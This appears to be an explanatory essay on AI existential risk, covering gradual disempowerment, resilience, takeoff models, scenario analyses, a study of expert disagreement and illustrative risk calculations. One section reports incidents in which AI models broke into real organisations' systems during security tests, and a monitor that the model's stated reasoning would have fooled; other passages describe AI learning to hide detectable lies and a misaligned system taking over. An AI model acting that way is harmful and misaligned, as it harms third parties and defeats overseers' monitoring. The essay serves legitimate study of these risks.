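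Such a breakdown might save people from disempowerment, but it could be a catastrophe in itself. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes an "accumulative" risk in which small disruptions weaken society until some event makes it collapse. Suppose a society can absorb 20 units of damage. AI-enabled fraud, hacking and propaganda do 3 units a year, and institutions repair 2. After 15 years it can absorb only 5 more, so a shock of 6 units, which it could have survived at the start, now destroys it. If institutions repaired 3 units a year, the damage would never build up. But a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers, and societies have recovered from wars and plagues.

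Permanence is also the hardest part of gradual disempowerment to establish, because people have overthrown dictators and won back rights many times. Kulveit and colleagues reply that past rulers needed human workers and soldiers. Rulers would no longer need them if machines could do practically everything, including mining, repairs and fighting. Until then, a strike or a mutiny could still force a change. The loss of influence might therefore begin with office work but become irreversible only much later, after robots had replaced people in physical jobs.

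### Institutions as a brake and a defence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more optimistic in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and getting businesses to adopt those products each have their own speed limits. They also expect people to remain in control and to spend a growing share of their work supervising AI.

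Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now expect AI to keep improving quickly but still think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They ask how drug testing could become faster and more efficient, rather than treating delays such as clinical trials as fixed. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When leading AI agents wrote research papers for one of their tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

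Kapoor and Narayanan's main remedy is resilience, which they define in a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. This means paying people to report security flaws and helping hospitals and schools fix theirs to protect against hackers, and checking who orders synthetic DNA to protect against engineered diseases. They prefer these measures to restrictions on powerful models because freely available models are only months behind the best ones. Restrictions would therefore gain little time unless governments made them far more severe.

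The same follow-up concedes that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for companies to change how they work. It also concedes that governments have done too little to improve resilience, partly because this requires many agencies to cooperate. This fits poorly with slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan judged preparations for catastrophic risks to be "on track". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people could control it without aligning it.

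Slow adoption of AI would not refute gradual disempowerment, which concerns where adoption leads rather than how long it takes. Resilience helps a society recover from a shock, but it doesn't restore the bargaining power people had as workers. Human supervisors would help only if competition left them time to check AI decisions and reject them. Slow adoption does provide time to protect voting rights, spread ownership and set rules for human approval while people still have enough power to insist on these measures.

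### Do small failures teach enough?

Slow progress is safer only if people learn from what goes wrong, and a recent case gives mixed evidence on whether they do. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but an outside partner's setup error had connected them. The company urged other AI developers to search their own records.

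In July, Anthropic said that the models apparently believed their targets were part of a simulation. It corrected this account in September after further investigation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic had also found a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records, found no others as serious, and gave METR wide access for an independent investigation.

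Anthropic learned from the incidents by recreating the most serious one as a test. The model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Anthropic cautions that these models really were in a simulation, as they said they believed, so the test may not predict how they would act elsewhere. It also found that one of its monitoring systems would have missed the incident because the model's stated reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

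Other details show how developers can learn of problems too late. The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after it had trained several newer models. It had seen milder versions of the same behaviour before, but its pre-release tests gave no warning of anything this severe. Anthropic had also left some safety exercises out of Mythos 5's training, which it now considers a mistake. An early version trained with them had scored slightly better on safety tests, but employees found the version without them more usable.

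The company calls the incidents "valuable warning shots", but Carlsmith gives three reasons why warnings may not be enough. Developers may fix the behaviour without fixing its cause, for example by punishing lies in a way that teaches an AI to avoid only the lies that can be detected. More capable systems may have fewer visible failures, which looks like improvement. And some developers may carry on despite the danger, which puts pressure on more careful rivals. Similarly, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and largely agreed about climate change by the 1980s, but emissions continued to grow.

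Repeated harmless failures can also make people complacent. If each incident had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of getting through fifty without one, and by then many people would regard such incidents as routine. Accidents have sometimes had the opposite effect. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led several countries to use much less nuclear power, perhaps too little. Governments seem most likely to react strongly when the harm is visible and they know who caused it.

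If AI levelled off near human ability, people could learn from incidents more reliably, because AI could not become much better at hiding its failures. Lessons from weak systems might stop working if AI could improve far beyond that level. Gradual disempowerment is harder to learn from in either case, because it can happen without any incident to investigate. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes and the share of popular culture that people still create. Governments would have to decide in advance which levels should trigger action, since each year's figures may look only slightly worse than the last.

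## Are these two assumptions enough to predict the outcome?

Complexity and range help predict how fast AI could improve and how capable it could become. They are much less useful for predicting who would control it or whether it would be safe, so models of AI risk usually include more variables. An early example, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), diagrams the combinations of events that could lead to a catastrophe and the points where people could intervene. Even without probabilities, such a diagram can show what a simpler forecast leaves out.

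### A network of linked questions

The summary report *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a much larger map of questions, from general beliefs about intelligence to the ways people could lose control of AI. An arrow between two questions means that the answer to one changes the likely answer to the other.

The part on takeoff, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, has four main inputs:

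- how hard it is to improve AI that is near the human level
- whether improvement gets exponentially harder beyond that level
- whether intelligence has an upper limit not far above people
- whether progress depends mainly on intelligence or on outside processes, such as slow experiments

How hard AI is to improve corresponds roughly to complexity, and the upper limit corresponds to headroom. Delays from outside processes correspond to neither. The network also includes which type of AI arrives first, when it arrives, and whether there is a hardware overhang.

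The project combines evidence from evolution, the brain, human history and machine learning to judge how hard AI is to improve. It considers separately whether a claim is true and how relevant it is to AI. Suppose biologists were sure that the cortex is uniform, and suppose a uniform cortex were twice as likely in a world where AI is easy to improve. The finding would turn even odds into odds of 2 to 1 that AI is easy to improve. The method treats findings as independent, so three like this would give odds of 8 to 1. If all three reflected the same feature of the brain, those odds would be far too high.

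The network has four outputs: whether there will be an intelligence explosion, whether ability will jump at around the human level without self-improvement, how fast the economy will grow, and whether many systems will have comparable power. Software alone leads to an explosion if improvement does not get exponentially harder, no limit lies just above the human level, and progress is limited mainly by intelligence. A simple design with vast room for improvement above the human level would therefore not be enough if every improvement had to wait for a slow experiment.

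The chance of a jump depends partly on how many breakthroughs are still missing. The project assumes they are all about the same size, so if three remain, the last one covers a third of the remaining distance, and if 100 remain, it covers 1 per cent. A jump can also happen if the last breakthrough is small but nothing works without it.

The project summarises four public positions like this:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
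|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump without self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Time for the economy to double | Ever shorter, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever shorter, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Weeks to months | Years or longer |
| Many comparable systems? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Yudkowsky's forecast starts from the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which he takes as evidence that one last discovery could cause a jump in AI ability. The project that made this discovery would be far ahead of the others. He also sees no nearby limit to intelligence and expects better AI to keep finding improvements, so the leader's progress would then accelerate. The change would be over before the economy had time to double at a moderate pace.

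Christiano agrees that AI will eventually cause an explosion, so in the network he and Yudkowsky give the same answers about the ceiling and about progress beyond the human level. They disagree about the last step, which Christiano expects to be one improvement among many. Projects slightly behind the leader would then have AI almost as good, so his column shows full doublings of the economy on the way and many comparable systems. The table predates Christiano's recent move towards faster forecasts, but it fits what the two-assumption framework predicts about complexity. Christiano and Yudkowsky have the same view of the headroom, but they expect different takeoffs because they disagree about the remaining discoveries.

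Other comparisons fit the framework less well. Hanson and the sceptic give the same three yes-or-no answers, but they predict economies that grow at very different speeds. In the network, growth without an explosion depends largely on how much farming and industry sped up growth in the past. Those past speedups suggest that the economy might next double in days or weeks. Hanson never denied that an AI economy would grow faster than today's. In a remark quoted in *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, he disputes that one AI system would outgrow the rest of the world.

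The same comparison also includes Daniel Kokotajlo, who agrees with Christiano that AI will change the world before it reaches a critical level, that an explosion will follow and that there will be no sudden jump. But Kokotajlo, unlike Christiano, expects one project to be able to gain a decisive advantage. This disagreement depends more on whether a leading project can keep its discoveries to itself than on the nature of intelligence.

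The network also has a weakness, because it treats intelligence, ability and economic usefulness as nearly the same thing. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of a language model whose accuracy on a test rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent. That gain could continue a smooth trend in accuracy, but the model's usefulness would jump if the gain let it plan a year ahead instead of a day. The two-assumption framework has the same problem whenever it treats a wide range of intelligence as a wide range of power.

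### Takahashi's four scenarios

Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, starts from what could stop AI from becoming more powerful. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023), translated from a 2018 paper, describes four outcomes.

| Scenario | What happens | What leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | AI stays below the human level and needs human instructions | Engineers cannot give AI enough autonomy at a realistic cost |
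| Ecosystem | Many AI systems depend on one another, and society cannot switch them off | Technical limits stop any system from becoming dominant |
| Multipolar | A system could become dominant, but none does | Treaties, limits built into AI, or chance |
| Single dominant system | One system can counter every move its opponents might make | It overcomes or avoids all the limits |

The first branch point is whether AI can act autonomously or, failing that, redesign itself until it can. Here Takahashi adds to the idea of complexity by considering how far a system's parts can be separated. Suppose a system has ten parts, each with 1,000 possible designs. If engineers can improve each part separately, they need to test at most 10,000 designs. If the value of each part depends on all the others, they may have to search 10^30 combinations. We therefore learn little from the number of parts alone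 about how hard a system is to improve.

AI has probably passed this branch point already. It has proved famous conjectures and can work alone for hours, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent limit below the human level.

Physical limits help determine whether the outcome is an ecosystem or one of the two more extreme scenarios. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. A switch in the computers of the late 2010s used about 10^−17 joules, some 3,500 times as much, so much more efficient machines are physically possible. But Takahashi expects conventional computers to need a great deal of energy to go far beyond human performance. Developing new hardware would also require slow physical experiments.

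Distance limits a large system too. A signal in an optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to reach the opposite side of the Earth, roughly as long as a human brain takes to respond. A mind spread across the planet could not combine all its information any faster than that. It could place copies of itself around the world to react locally, but the copies would sometimes act on different information.

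For much the same reason as Naam, Takahashi doubts that being slightly better at prediction would let one system dominate the others. But a system could gain a temporary advantage by luck and make it permanent before the others caught up. Takahashi compares this to a "frozen accident" in evolution, a chance event that fixes the path of everything that follows.

The multipolar scenario and the scenario with a single dominant system rest on the same technical assumptions, so comparing them directly tests whether the framework can predict the outcome. In two hypothetical worlds, intelligence is equally simple and its range equally wide. In both, a company discovers how to build superhuman AI six months before anyone else, and its system is misaligned.

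The facts about intelligence are identical in both worlds, but only the first ends in catastrophe. In the first, the company keeps its method secret and spends its profits on most of the available chips. By the time rivals discover the method, the system controls too much for them to catch up. In the second, governments have already agreed to inspect large data centres and limit how much computing power any one system may use. Inspectors find the problem while the system is still small, and the company has to correct it. Rivals then catch up, and no system becomes dominant.

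Takahashi assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. He also assumes that technology spreads at a constant rate and that differences in power tend to even out, which favours outcomes with many systems. If AI helped a leader extend its lead faster than its discoveries spread to rivals, a single dominant system would be more likely than his assumptions suggest.

### Which premises divide people?

If complexity and range were the main source of disagreement about AI risk, they should feature in most arguments about it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests said about AI in nearly 500 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from April 2018 to March 2026.

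Two language models independently broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, including premises the speaker left unstated. A third model compared their answers and produced the final version. Each premise was a claim about present or past facts, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196.

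The language models then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. The models looked for conflicting premises and identified the "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

| Type of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
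|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | 5.5% | 4.0% |

The speakers disagreed mostly about how AI works and what will happen, and much less about values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good AI systems protecting people from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects AI to keep changing itself and thinks people would get no second chance after a fatal mistake. Evidence about complexity and range could help them agree on how gradual progress will be, but not on whether people could recover from a failure.

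Koçak and colleagues grouped the causal arguments about existential risk under five questions. Only about a quarter of the arguments were about how quickly decisive abilities could emerge. Slightly more were about whether people can control AI's motives and behaviour. The rest were about human misuse, whether AI would protect or replace humanity, and whether precautions are premature.

These shares don't measure how much each question affects anyone's estimate of the risk. One argument about takeoff could matter more to a speaker than five about misuse. One host also chose all the guests. The human reviewers checked how the models extracted the arguments, which is easier than deciding where two arguments clash. Still, the study is good evidence that people can disagree about AI risk for many reasons besides takeoff.

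### What the two assumptions leave out

The most important factor the two assumptions leave out is how hard it is to align AI. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence*, from the same series as the takeoff network, distinguishes aligning a system before it becomes powerful from correcting its mistakes along the way. A sudden takeoff mainly makes correction harder, because people have less time to notice what is wrong. Even a very fast takeoff might be safe if developers already had a reliable method of alignment. Slow progress would give them more chances to find one, but might not save them if no method worked.

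Control of computing power also matters. The same work counts a project as having taken over the world economically, without attacking anyone, once it produces more than half of world output. Suppose a project's output doubles every month, the rest of the economy stands still, and rivals are six months behind. A project that starts with 0.1 per cent of world output will have about 6 per cent when its rivals arrive. One that starts with 2 per cent will have about 57 per cent, enough to have taken over, even though its speed of progress and its lead are the same.

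A project that could manipulate people might need much less than half of world output to take over. Hitler, for example, gained control of Germany mainly through its political system, without first owning most of its economy. This makes it hard to estimate how much intelligence or wealth would be enough.

Secrecy affects how long people have to respond. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI could improve very quickly inside a company's laboratory while the economy changed slowly, so outsiders might see little until the company released its systems. Governments could therefore have very different amounts of warning before two takeoffs of the same speed.

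Political choices can change both fast and slow scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that unrest could interrupt a gradual loss of human influence. It also notes that the future depends on both whether alignment has succeeded and whether people believe it has. Resistance might come too late if the public wrongly trusted AI, or governments might restrict safe systems if the public wrongly feared them.

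Competition would still be dangerous even if alignment were solved. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* includes an outcome in which AI does what its users want, but rivalry between those users destroys most of what people value.

### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the two assumptions could matter compared with everything else. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that intelligence is simple and an independent 70 per cent chance that its range is wide. The chance of each combination in the four-way grid is then the product of two probabilities. For example, the chance of simple intelligence with a wide range is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 per cent.

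Each combination also needs a conditional risk, the chance of an existential catastrophe if that combination is true. Multiplying this risk by the chance of the combination gives its contribution to the total risk.

| Combination (illustrative) | Chance | Conditional risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, wide | 28% | 30% | 8.4% |
| Complex, wide | 42% | 15% | 6.3% |
| Simple, narrow | 12% | 5% | 0.6% |
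| Complex, narrow | 18% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Total | 100% | | 16.2% |

To find out which inputs matter most, we can change them one at a time. The next table shows what happens when we raise or lower the probability of each assumption by 20 percentage points, and when we halve or double each conditional risk.

| Input changed (illustrative) | Values tried | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that intelligence is simple | 20% to 60% | 14.1% to 18.3% |
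| Chance that the range is wide | 50% to 90% | 13.0% to 19.4% |
| Risk if simple and wide | 15% to 60% | 12.0% to 24.6% |
| Risk if complex and wide | 7.5% to 30% | 13.1% to 22.5% |
| Risk if simple and narrow | 2.5% to 10% | 15.9% to 16.8% |
| Risk if complex and narrow | 2.5% to 10% | 15.8% to 17.1% |

The risk if intelligence is simple and its range is wide matters most here, though that ranking depends partly on the values tried. If researchers proved that intelligence was complex, the total risk would fall to 12 per cent, and if they proved that it was simple, the total would rise to 22.5 per cent. Certainty about range would make a larger difference, since the total would be 5 per cent if the range was narrow and 21 per cent if it was wide.

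An omitted variable can matter even more, because it may affect all four combinations at once. For example, the total would be 8.1 per cent if alignment were easy enough to halve every conditional risk, and 32.4 per cent if it were hard enough to double them. With these numbers, a twofold change in risk due to the difficulty of alignment matters more than knowing for certain whether intelligence is simple or whether its range is wide.

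The two assumptions may also be correlated, because a system with thousands of independent parts would be harder to push far beyond the human level. Suppose the overall chances stay at 40 per cent that intelligence is simple and 70 per cent that its range is wide, but the range is wide in 90 per cent of the simple cases and 57 per cent of the complex ones. The chances in the grid then become 36 per cent for simple and wide, 34 per cent for complex and wide, 4 per cent for simple and narrow, and 26 per cent for complex and narrow.

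The total risk rises only from 16.2 to 17.4 per cent. But evidence about complexity becomes much more informative, because it is also evidence about range. Proof that intelligence was simple would raise the total to 27.5 per cent, and proof that it was complex would lower it to 10.7 per cent, a gap of 16.8 percentage points, up from 10.5. Someone who treats the assumptions as independent could therefore get the total nearly right but react too weakly to new evidence.

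Real estimates of these inputs would also be mostly guesses. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) observes that little empirical evidence exists for judging the chance of an AI catastrophe, and recommends that analysts supplement probabilities with other tools for handling uncertainty.

Experts' guesses vary widely too. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a later part of the same modelling project, notes that it would be unusual for one meteorologist to predict a 15 per cent chance of rain and another 80 per cent, but disagreements that large are normal among experts on AI risk. It therefore adds a separate layer of probability for the differences between experts. If half of them put the risk at 2 per cent and the other half at 30.4 per cent, the average would be 16.2 per cent, the same as in the first calculation, even though no expert gave that figure.
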